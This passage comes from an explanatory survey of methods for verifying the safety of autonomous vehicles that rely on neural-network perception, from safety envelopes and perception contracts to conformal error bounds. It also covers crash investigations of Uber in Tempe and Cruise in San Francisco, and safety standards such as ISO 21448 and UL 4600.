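In a simple simulation, the network reached more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the safety check worked. But the real vehicle responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. After the researchers retrained the network on a more realistic simulation, it followed the planned path more closely than the vehicle's existing controller, though it sometimes accelerated too aggressively. The safety check still relied on the simple model, so the researchers could not yet use it on the real vehicle.

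Prebet and colleagues tested two kinds of run-time check with their first highway network. One replaces any forbidden action with a fallback, braking. The other, called shielding, picks the allowed action that the network scored highest. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated trips for each combination, all starting from states where the car could still avoid a crash. The reward is the simulator's score for driving.

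| Car ahead | Network alone | With override | With shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | No crashes, reward 17.63 | No crashes, reward 16.72 | No crashes, reward 17.63 |
| Emergency stop, controlled car has weakest brakes | 99.6% crash, reward 5.44 | No crashes, reward 16.47 | No crashes, reward 16.47 |

In ordinary traffic, where there were no crashes to prevent, overriding reduced the reward by about 5 per cent and shielding did not reduce it. Behind a car making an emergency stop, either check prevented nearly 1,000 crashes. Because the simulator differs from the model, these good test results are not a proof.

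### What an envelope costs

An envelope has to allow for the worst case, so it forbids some actions that would have turned out to be safe. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the one behind makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If both brake at exactly 8 metres per second squared, the highway rule requires a gap of just over 2 metres. If engineers can guarantee only 6 metres per second squared of braking for the rear car, the minimum gap rises to 10.3 metres, even when its brakes achieve 8. If they assume that the front car could stop instantly, the minimum becomes 27 metres with rear braking of 8, or 35 metres with 6. In dense traffic, other cars would constantly cut in front of a car that kept such gaps.

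Finding an envelope gets harder as the number of road users grows. Prebet and colleagues proved separate results for a car ahead and a car behind. In the second, the car behind may accelerate as hard as it can, so the controlled car's fallback is to accelerate too. A car between two others might have to brake for the one ahead and accelerate for the one behind, and no action would then satisfy both rules. RSS avoids this conflict by making the rear driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, but its proof fails if other people don't drive as it assumes. Junctions, pedestrians and lane changes would all need similar assumptions.

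The envelope also assumes that the state is known. The 27-metre rule needs the distance to the obstacle, which the toy car's detector is supposed to help establish. On a test track, engineers can measure the distance independently and mark a miss at 26 metres as a failure. But a run-time check on the road that gets its distances from the same detector will not flag the miss, because the detector has reported no obstacle. A check that uses radar would catch the miss only if the radar detected the obstacle.

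### What is left of the dispute

If the toy car may start in any state in S, the envelope test and trajectory safety are equivalent. A controller that passes the test in every state never crashes, and one that fails in some state will crash if it starts there, because it leaves S and can no longer stop.

If fewer starts are permitted, or the envelope is stricter, a controller can fail the test and still be safe. For example, a controller might always brake at 40 metres but keep cruising if it found itself at 26. It fails the test, but a car that starts 60 metres away will brake at 40, so it never reaches 26 metres at full speed. Engineers may still want to fix this fault, because a pedestrian can step out 26 metres ahead.

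Because of this near-equivalence, it matters less whether an evaluator looks at outputs or trajectories. Engineers can prove a claim about every trajectory by checking outputs one at a time, without running the closed loop, and when a check fails, they know which decision to correct. Defenders of accuracy had claimed these advantages for their own standard.

The envelope supports the trajectory-safety view of what makes an output wrong. The 27 metres depend on the car's speed, its brakes and the time between decisions, so an error that passes with the current brakes can fail with weaker ones, even on the same image.

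The controller must also pass the envelope's test in every state of the invariant, not just on average. An evaluator can estimate how often the controller fails by checking a sample of decisions, but showing that it never fails requires a proof that covers every one of those states.

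## What a camera system must still get right: bounds on perception error

The 27-metre rule determines when the toy car must brake, but a car with a camera has to estimate the gap from images. To rely on the rule, engineers need to know how wrong the estimate can be without making the car brake too late.

### No equation for a photograph

A line of trigonometry could predict the racing car's lidar readings, but a camera image also depends on the light, the weather, the road surface and the condition of the lane markings. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) write the image as s(x, e), where x is the state of the vehicle and e is everything in the environment that affects the image. Because nobody can list everything in e, and some of it changes during a drive, they see no sense in trying to prove anything mathematically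 about s.

The networks are also too large to verify. The one in their lane-keeping study takes in 393,216 numbers per image, far more than any network in the 2026 verification competition. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that perception networks can have billions of parameters. Some researchers train a second network to generate the images, but they must then show that its images match real ones.

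Engineers usually leave the image out of the proof and replace the camera and the network with a bound on their combined error. The bound can vary with the vehicle's state. They prove that the vehicle is safe with any perception system that stays within the bound, then test whether the real system stays within it.

Suppose the toy car is travelling at 20 metres per second, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and brakes as soon as it estimates the gap at 40 metres or less. While the true gap is more than 27 metres, any estimate is safe, because the car can still brake in time at the next decision. Between 27 and 25 metres, the estimate must be 40 metres or less, so at 27 metres it can be up to 13 metres too high. Estimates that are too low can't make the car hit the obstacle, though they can make it stop early. A single bound for all distances would have to be 13 metres, which would rule out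 a detector for a harmless 20-metre error at a gap of 60 metres.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign calls such a bound a perception contract. For each state x in an invariant, the contract gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: in every state of the invariant, and in every environment the contract covers, the network's estimate is in M(x).
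2. Correctness: if the vehicle is in the invariant and the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the vehicle is still in the invariant at the next step.

If both correctness and conformance hold, the vehicle never leaves the invariant, by the same step-by-step argument that justifies a safety envelope. Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller, the vehicle's equations and the set M(x). A network verifier can't prove conformance, because it relates a network's outputs to its inputs, and the car's true position is not an input. Engineers have to test conformance on images for which they know the true position.

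Hsieh and colleagues built an early version, which they called an abstraction, for a simulated electric car that follows a lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software estimates the car's distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The controller steers by ψ + arctan(Kd/v), up to a maximum angle, where v is the speed and K is a constant. The car must stay within 2 metres of the centre.

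The researchers considered states up to 1.2 metres from the centre and up to 15 degrees out of line. They divided these into cells, for example 0.3 metres by 3 degrees, and did the following for each cell:

1. They generated at least 300 images, on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the system's estimate from the true values, which accounts for any consistent bias.
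2. They computed the smallest departure from this prediction that could make the car break the requirement at the next step. The safe radius is just below that.
3. They used CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, to confirm that the controller's code met the requirement for every estimate within the radius.
4. They generated new images and counted how often the system's estimate fell within the radius.

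The second step is an optimisation problem. If z\* is the true value of the two quantities and z is an estimate of them, the limit on the radius is:

r = the minimum of ‖z − (Az\* + b)‖, over all x in the cell and all z for which f(x, g(z)) breaks the requirement.

A and b come from the fitted formula, g is the controller, and f gives the vehicle's next state. The network affects this calculation only through A and b. The vehicle and its controller determine how much error is tolerable.

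In several of the smallest cells, more than 90 per cent of the estimates were within the radius. Smaller cells did better because a linear formula fits a short range more closely, and because one difficult state reduces the radius only for a small area. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised the share of estimates within the radius.

In a band of cells through the lane centre, however, very few estimates were within the safe radius. To prove that the car stays in its lane, Hsieh and colleagues required that its tracking error never grow from one step to the next. When the car is almost aligned, nearly any mistake makes that error grow, so the safe radius shrinks towards zero. A car that drifts from 1 centimetre off-centre to 2 centimetres breaks this requirement but is in no danger of leaving the lane. The poor results in this band are a reason to look for a better requirement before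 retraining LaneNet.

The same pattern appeared with a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of plants. The robot hits the corn if it strays more than 22.8 centimetres from the middle, and its network becomes highly inaccurate if it turns more than 30 degrees out of line. The tests covered corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the share of estimates within the radius as the probability that the vehicle is safe. They spread their test positions evenly over each cell, but a real car would not visit positions that evenly or meet the same mix of conditions. Also, a single estimate outside the radius does not necessarily lead to a crash.

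Engineers can use contracts to work out the conditions in which a system is safe to operate. They start with a wide range and narrow it until both parts of the contract hold. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers used this procedure to find ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which an aircraft could land using a camera.

### Acting on the worst state that fits

A car can't check its own contract on the road, because it would need to know the true state to look up M(x). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract in reverse. They work out which states could have produced a given estimate, and control the car as if it were in the riskiest one. If the toy car's estimate is 45 metres and the true gap could be anything from 32 to 50, the car acts as if the gap were 32 metres. Mitra and colleagues described a similar method in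 2025.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cruise control with lane keeping, in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it was given the true positions, but only in the nine with clear skies when it relied on LaneNet and an object detector. In the other 45, which had rain and fog, it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average only 2.8 per cent longer to finish than with perfect perception.

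The researchers trained a network on about 5,000 examples to predict which states could have produced each estimate. On test data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Their theorem guarantees safety only if the set always contains the true state, and they traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when it did not. Nine of those failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, although all three used the same perception networks, so whether a perception error causes a crash can depend on the controller.

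### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

A contract specifies which estimates are permitted, but not how often forbidden ones occur. Other researchers include the frequency of each error in the model. They start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true class.

Mitra and colleagues describe a study of an aircraft that uses a camera to stay on a taxiway. The study's researchers grouped the aircraft's true positions into classes and measured a confusion matrix on a representative set of images. They combined the matrix with the aircraft's motion and its controller to get a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program such as PRISM or Storm can then calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

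A small invented example shows the calculation. Suppose the aircraft is either in the centre of the taxiway or at its edge, and the network has this confusion matrix:

| True position | Network reports centre | Network reports edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 98% | 2% |
| Edge | 5% | 95% |

If the network reports "centre", the aircraft goes straight on. If it reports "edge", the aircraft makes a turn that would bring it back from the edge. A wrong report in the centre therefore sends the aircraft to the edge, and a wrong report at the edge sends it off the taxiway. The entries in the matrix become the probabilities of moving between states:

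- From the centre, the aircraft stays there with probability 0.98 and moves to the edge with probability 0.02.
- From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.95 and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.05.

Starting from the centre, the aircraft leaves the taxiway after 1,020 decisions on average. The probability that it leaves within 100 decisions is 9.3 per cent.

Suppose engineers halve the error rate at the edge, from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The aircraft spends only about 2 per cent of its time there, so the network's overall accuracy rises only from 97.94 to 97.99 per cent. But the probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 decisions falls by half, to 4.7 per cent.

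The result also depends on how many images the engineers had. If the 5 per cent comes from five errors in 100 images, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. The probability of leaving within 100 decisions could then be from 3 to 20 per cent. The taxiing study therefore calculated confidence intervals as well as single estimates. It also used an analysis of the network to filter out unreliable inputs while the aircraft was moving.

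The calculation assumes that, given the true position, each error is independent of earlier ones. Correlated errors can make the answer badly wrong. If glare causes every error and always lasts for two decisions, the first wrong report sends the aircraft to the edge and the second sends it off the taxiway. The probability of leaving the taxiway within 100 decisions is then 86 per cent, although the matrix could be the same.

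Several methods use such models to design parts of the system. DeepDECS searches for a controller that meets its requirements despite the network's errors. With Pacti, a tool for calculating with contracts, engineers can start from the minimum probability of success they want for the whole system and derive a confusion matrix that the network has to achieve. For object detectors, researchers have made separate matrices for different distances, since missing a pedestrian matters more at 10 metres than at 100.

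A follow-up to the taxiing study avoids probabilities. It assumes that the network could report anything at any time, then uses a program to work out which sequences of reports would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. In the small example, the network must never report "centre", even once, after the aircraft has reached the edge. In a more realistic model, where the aircraft drifts off only after several wrong reports, some sequences with errors would still keep it on the taxiway.

 

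### Misses that last

Engineers can allow for persistent errors by making detection part of the Markov chain. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks such as following another car. In the simplest version of the model, the chain switches at random between a mode where the car has a measurement and one where it doesn't. Each measurement also contains random noise.

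Let x be the car's deviation from where it should be. Yan and colleagues prove that the average of x² stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices P(i), one for each mode i, such that:

A(i)ᵀP(i) + P(i)A(i) + Σⱼ qᵢⱼP(j) < 0 for every mode i.

A(i) describes how the deviation changes in mode i with the controller running, and qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from mode i to mode j.

Suppose the deviation is a single variable x that follows x′ = −x while the car has a measurement and x′ = 0.5x while it has none. If misses begin at a rate of p per second and end at a rate of q per second, the condition becomes p < 2q − 2. When misses last half a second on average, q is 2, so the condition holds if the car has measurements for more than half a second at a time on average. When misses last a second or more on average, q is at most 1 and the condition fails, however rare the misses are. This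 agrees with the simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, in which long gaps did the most harm.

Bounding a car's average squared deviation is a weaker result than trajectory safety, because the car can still occasionally deviate far enough to hit something. The model is also linear, so engineers have to deal separately with a real vehicle's nonlinear behavior.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of turning a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of N drives and sort the N values. For a chosen failure probability α, the bound is the value in position

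⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 drives and α = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest value. The largest error in the next drive is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is no higher than the 95th value is at least 95 per cent.

The argument holds only if the drives are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Successive frames of one drive are not exchangeable, because each resembles the last. Taking the largest error from each drive avoids this problem. Errors within a drive can then be correlated in any way, which the calculation for the taxiing aircraft did not allow.

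A single bound on perception error for the whole drive has to cover the places where the error is largest. If a car's error reaches 30 centimetres at corners but only 2 on straights, the safety proof has to allow for 30 everywhere, so the proof may fail even though the car is safe.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the states into regions and calculates an error bound for each. It also divides the permitted failure probability among the bounds. With five regions and a total of 5 per cent, each bound could fail on 1 per cent of drives, because the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum. Each bound must hold more often than it would alone, which makes it larger, but the bounds in regions where perception is easy can still be much smaller than a global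 one. A search program chooses the region boundaries and each region's share of the 5 per cent.

Verisig then computes the reachable sets, allowing any error up to the bound for the region the car is in. The whole trajectory stays inside these sets with at least 95 per cent probability.

Geng and colleagues compared their method with an existing one whose bounds vary with time instead of position. For Mountain Car, a network estimated the car's position from blurred images. For the F1/10 racing car, a network and a filter used 21 lidar rays to estimate the car's position and heading relative to a planned path. The table compares the smallest reachable sets each method produced.

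| Problem | Bounds vary with | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | State (7 regions) | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | Time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | State (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the sets were 21 per cent smaller, but verification took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets differed in size by only half a per cent, but the state-dependent bounds proved that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls, about a centimetre more than the time-based bounds did. With too few regions, the new method did worse than the old one on both problems.

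Following separate branches took much of the time for the racing car, because its controller always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches to keep at most 300. Lowering the limit to 25 cut the time to 49 hours, but also reduced the distance they could prove to 9 centimetres.

### Combining proofs, guarantees and tests

A car often has several sensors, and engineers may know more about some than others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines different kinds of evidence about components into one probability for the whole system.

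Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. They assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. If two of the three readings are within a given margin of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the third reading is. So when both guarantees apply, they can prove that the median is accurate without testing the camera.

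Both guarantees applied in 35 per cent of the scenarios, so the researchers spent all their simulation time on the other 65 per cent. They also proved that the controller brakes fully when the estimated distance is too short, and assumed a 99 per cent probability that full braking slows the car as expected. After eight hours of simulation, they showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, the same amount of simulation gave a minimum of 91.55 per cent. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81 per cent with the guarantees and 99.61 per cent without them.

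The simulated sensors add an error to the true distance, so neither example includes a real camera network. Vin and colleagues say their results are sound for the simulated system and leave the simulation-to-reality gap to future work.

### When the road differs from the test

All of these methods require some measure of accuracy, but they change what counts as an error and how much each error matters. For the toy car, an evaluator would look at images taken between 27 and 25 metres from the obstacle and count how often the estimate was above 40. Larger errors at 60 metres would not count. Machine-learning evaluators already know how to make such measurements, but they need the trajectory requirement to choose which ones to make.

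A proof that the car is safe as long as its perception error stays within a bound is still valid in the rain, but engineers who tested the error only in dry weather have no evidence that it stays within the bound when it rains. Suppose a conformal bound holds on 95 per cent of dry drives but only half of wet ones. If one drive in ten is wet, the bound holds on 90.5 per cent of drives. For a car in a rainy city, it will hold much less often.

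Geng and colleagues avoided one such mismatch in Mountain Car. They trained the network on images without blur but calculated the bounds from runs with blur, so the bounds allowed for the larger errors. Engineers could likewise allow for the reflections that made the racing car fail in the real corridor without writing an equation for them, but only if their test drives included similar reflections. Changing the controller can also invalidate the bounds, because the car will then encounter different states and images.

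Even with matching data, bounding rare failures requires many drives. The conformal formula gives a finite bound only if N is at least 1/α − 1. A bound that holds with 95 per cent probability therefore needs at least 19 drives, and one that fails on no more than one drive in a million needs at least 999,999. If the perception error exceeds the bound during a drive, the proof no longer covers that drive, although a crash does not always follow.

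A company can limit its cars to conditions like those in its tests, but it then needs a reliable way to tell when conditions have changed. If the cars use their cameras for this, engineers also have to test how well the cars detect such changes.

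## What crash investigations and safety standards count as failure

Crash investigators start from a trajectory they know was unsafe and work backwards through the recorded outputs, the rules that acted on them, and the actions of the people who were supposed to supervise the car.

### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the system's own data to reconstruct the last few seconds:

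| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
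| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Holds off braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

Uber's software used an object's label to predict where the object would go. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. It also used the object's earlier positions, but only while the label stayed the same, so each time the label changed, the software discarded the evidence that the woman was walking across the road.

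One correct label would probably not have saved the pedestrian. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it might have predicted the crossing from her measured speed if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously. A single correct label among the wrong ones would have raised the system's accuracy, but the change of label would have made the software discard her earlier positions again.

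The prediction also had to come early enough. Unless it treated the situation as an emergency, the software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so the system had to predict the crossing a little over two seconds before the impact. It first predicted 1.2 seconds before the impact that she would be in the car's path, and it still had the wrong label for her then.

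By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the limits allowed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so in such emergencies the software held off braking for a second and relied on the operator to react. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software slowed the car only gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, full braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph, even if every label had stayed the same.

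The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors and using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

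Uber later ran a simulation with newer software, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The new software also predicted that she would cross the road, so the simulation doesn't show that the label alone made the difference.

Uber's driving record gave little warning of the crash. Its test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, a total of roughly 560,000 miles. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence about fatal crashes. A detection test might not have given much warning either, since the system detected the woman from about 107 metres away and tracked her until the impact. Volk and colleagues cite the crash in arguing that perception scores should give more weight to whether labels stay consistent over time.

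### San Francisco, 2023: the second movement

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned investigations from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines details from both into a single timeline.

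After the robotaxi hit the woman, its software classified the collision as a side impact, although she was under the car. The software relied on tracking from just before the collision, when the car's body largely hid her from its lidar. Because of the misclassification, the car tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk of another crash. It began to move about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

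The car dragged the pedestrian for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body made a wheel spin, which the software detected as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent also found that the car did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

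This misclassification led more directly to harm than any single label in Tempe. If the software had recognised that a person was under the car, the car would presumably have stayed still. But a different rule could have prevented the dragging without better classification. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

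The first impact is harder to trace to a wrong label. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Koopman's timeline shows that tracking of the woman became intermittent after the Nissan hit her, about two seconds before the robotaxi did.

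Even while the car was tracking the woman and the Nissan correctly, its software did not account for the possibility that they might collide. Yet 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. The woman entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided her completely, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later.

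A standard based on blame might excuse the first impact, since Quinn Emanuel concluded that it would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. But Koopman points out that the robotaxi had earlier accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, which may have broken a California traffic rule. The Nissan driver's role is a much weaker excuse for the dragging, because the robotaxi had already stopped before dragging her.

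Engineers who write trajectory requirements also have to decide what the car must do after a collision. If they test only whether the gap stays above zero, a car that stays still after hitting someone fails in the same way as one that drags the person along the road.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later over the car's behavior and the company's alleged failure to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, found that company staff had played or tried to play the full video in their briefings but had not pointed out the dragging.

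### Atlanta, 2025: driving around a school bus

A car can also fail without hitting anyone. In October 2025 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its robotaxis passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. According to NHTSA's file, the robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side. In December, after similar reports from Austin, Texas, Waymo filed a recall to correct the software in about 3,000 vehicles.

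The robotaxi never touched another road user, so its trajectory would satisfy a requirement that only forbids contact. Engineers would need to add a rule that the car must not pass a school bus while the bus's stop signals are on. After stopping, the car would have to keep deciding to wait until the signals turn off.

The robotaxi made the wrong manoeuvre, but perception may have contributed. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the lights and stop arm were not visible from the car's position. If so, the car may have had no direct evidence that the signals were on, although a cautious driver might still have waited beside a stopped school bus.

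### When several causes could each have been enough

An attentive operator, the Volvo's own emergency braking, or an earlier prediction of the woman's path might each have prevented the death in Tempe. The objection that a failed trajectory does not identify the fault therefore applies to real crashes too.

Counterfactual reasoning gives the wrong answer if two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest and either match alone would have burned it down. Removing just one match would not have saved the forest, so by that reasoning neither match is a cause. The theory of actual causality deals with such cases.

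Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applied the theory to simulated crashes. The researchers, from King's College London and Rice University, studied a car that uses a neural network and lidar to drive along a track with round obstacles. They explain each crash by finding the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces it:

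1. List the obstacles that the car's sensor detected during the run.
2. Remove some of them and run the simulation again.
3. Check whether the car still hits the same obstacle. If it crashes somewhere else, that counts as a different failure.
4. Repeat with other combinations, and keep the smallest set that produces the original crash.

The experiments covered 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles. The median explanation contained two obstacles on the simplest tracks and three on the most crowded. On tracks with 15 obstacles, trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulations. A faster method removed obstacles at random to estimate how much each one mattered, then tried the most important ones first. It needed a median of 399 and found equally small explanations.

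The faster method ranks obstacles by their degree of responsibility. This is 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest set of changes that includes the obstacle, would have altered the outcome, and contains no unnecessary changes. An obstacle's responsibility is 1 if removing it alone would have prevented the crash, and 1/2 if it would have taken removing one other obstacle as well.

The same measure applies to a network's decisions. In the earlier braking example, a correct label in any one of the 18 missed frames would have prevented the crash, so each miss has a responsibility of 1, although only the last one failed the safety envelope's test. If the car had needed three detections in a row before braking, each miss would have a responsibility of one third.

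Many factors can get the highest responsibility score, because the scores are not shares of blame that add up to 1. A follow-up paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented a crash. All five have a responsibility of 1, although three of them are enough to reproduce the crash.

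To separate them, the researchers consider moving obstacles as well as removing them. They replace 1/n with 1/(1 + d), where d measures the smallest change in the obstacles' positions that would have altered the outcome. The three obstacles that reproduce the crash then score an estimated 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two score 0.38 and 0.36. A score of 0.90 means that a very small change would have altered the outcome.

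These methods identify obstacles that together produce a crash, but not which of the network's decisions was wrong, because they treat the network as a black box. They also require a simulator that can reproduce the crash and rerun it many times with changes. Investigators of a real crash rarely have a simulator that covers everything relevant. In Tempe, for example, investigators would have had to consider Uber's decision, about five months earlier, to stop putting a second operator in each car.

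### Failures with nothing broken

Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the Tempe trip, and Exponent found no hardware or software faults that caused the San Francisco crash. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for car electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. The newer ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

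ISO 21448 calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, such as Uber's failure to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, or a limit on performance, such as unstable labels. The weakness can lead to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition occurs, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

Under this standard, hazardous behaviour is something the vehicle does, such as failing to brake, and a wrong label is a possible cause of it. Companies have to test known triggering conditions and search for unknown ones. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk and provide evidence that the vehicle meets them.

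ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers a vehicle's learned components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement among its members than a full international standard. Engineers derive requirements for the component and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements. They must show, for example, that the training and test data cover the conditions in which the car will drive. The specification sets no general pass mark for accuracy, because the accuracy a component needs depends on its role in the vehicle.

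### From a claim about the car to a test of the detector

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for autonomous vehicles, and Koopman led its drafting. It was first published in 2020, with a third edition in 2023. A company that follows it writes a safety case, which begins with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company divides this into smaller claims and supports each with an argument and evidence. UL 4600 lists many hazards and questions that the case has to address, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum accuracy.

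The Tempe crash can show how a claim about a car leads to a test of one of its components. Suppose a company claims that its car, at 44 mph, will stop for a person crossing away from a crosswalk. With Uber's normal braking limits, the car needs about 41 metres to stop. If the software needs one second of tracking to predict a crossing, the car travels about 20 metres before it can start braking, so tracking has to begin at least 61 metres from the person.

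The company can then test how often its perception system tracks a crossing person without interruption from 61 metres to 41. A label change from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" can be critical if the software then discards earlier positions, as Uber's did, but it need not count as a failure if the software keeps them. A perception contract is a more formal way to state such a condition. The company also has to test the prediction and the brakes, then check that the parts work together in the whole vehicle.

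UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It has been in force since 2021 in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It includes requirements for both individual decisions and the whole trajectory. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

The original version gave an exact rule for a slower car cutting in. If its sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and it kept a steady speed, the system had to avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact was more than

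v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is equivalent to braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the system had to avoid any collision with more than 1.18 seconds left, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres.

The same version also required sensors to detect other vehicles at least 46 metres ahead at the maximum permitted speed of 60 km/h. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and required longer detection ranges at higher speeds. UN regulators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which relies on safety cases and audits of manufacturers as well as driving tests.

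### An outside review of a safety case

Aurora, a US company that runs driverless trucks, asked the engineering firm Edge Case to review its safety case. Aurora's published framework divides the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe into five parts. The trucks must drive proficiently, stay safe when something fails, and withstand misuse and unavoidable events. The company must also keep improving them and be trustworthy. Aurora's evidence includes engineering analyses, simulations, closed-course tests and data from public roads.

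Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that Edge Case spent three months reviewing the safety case. Edge Case examined the structure of the argument and a representative sample of the evidence, and compared Aurora's documents with NHTSA guidance, UL 4600, ISO 26262 and an industry framework. It concluded that the case was well structured, broadly in line with good practice and actively maintained.

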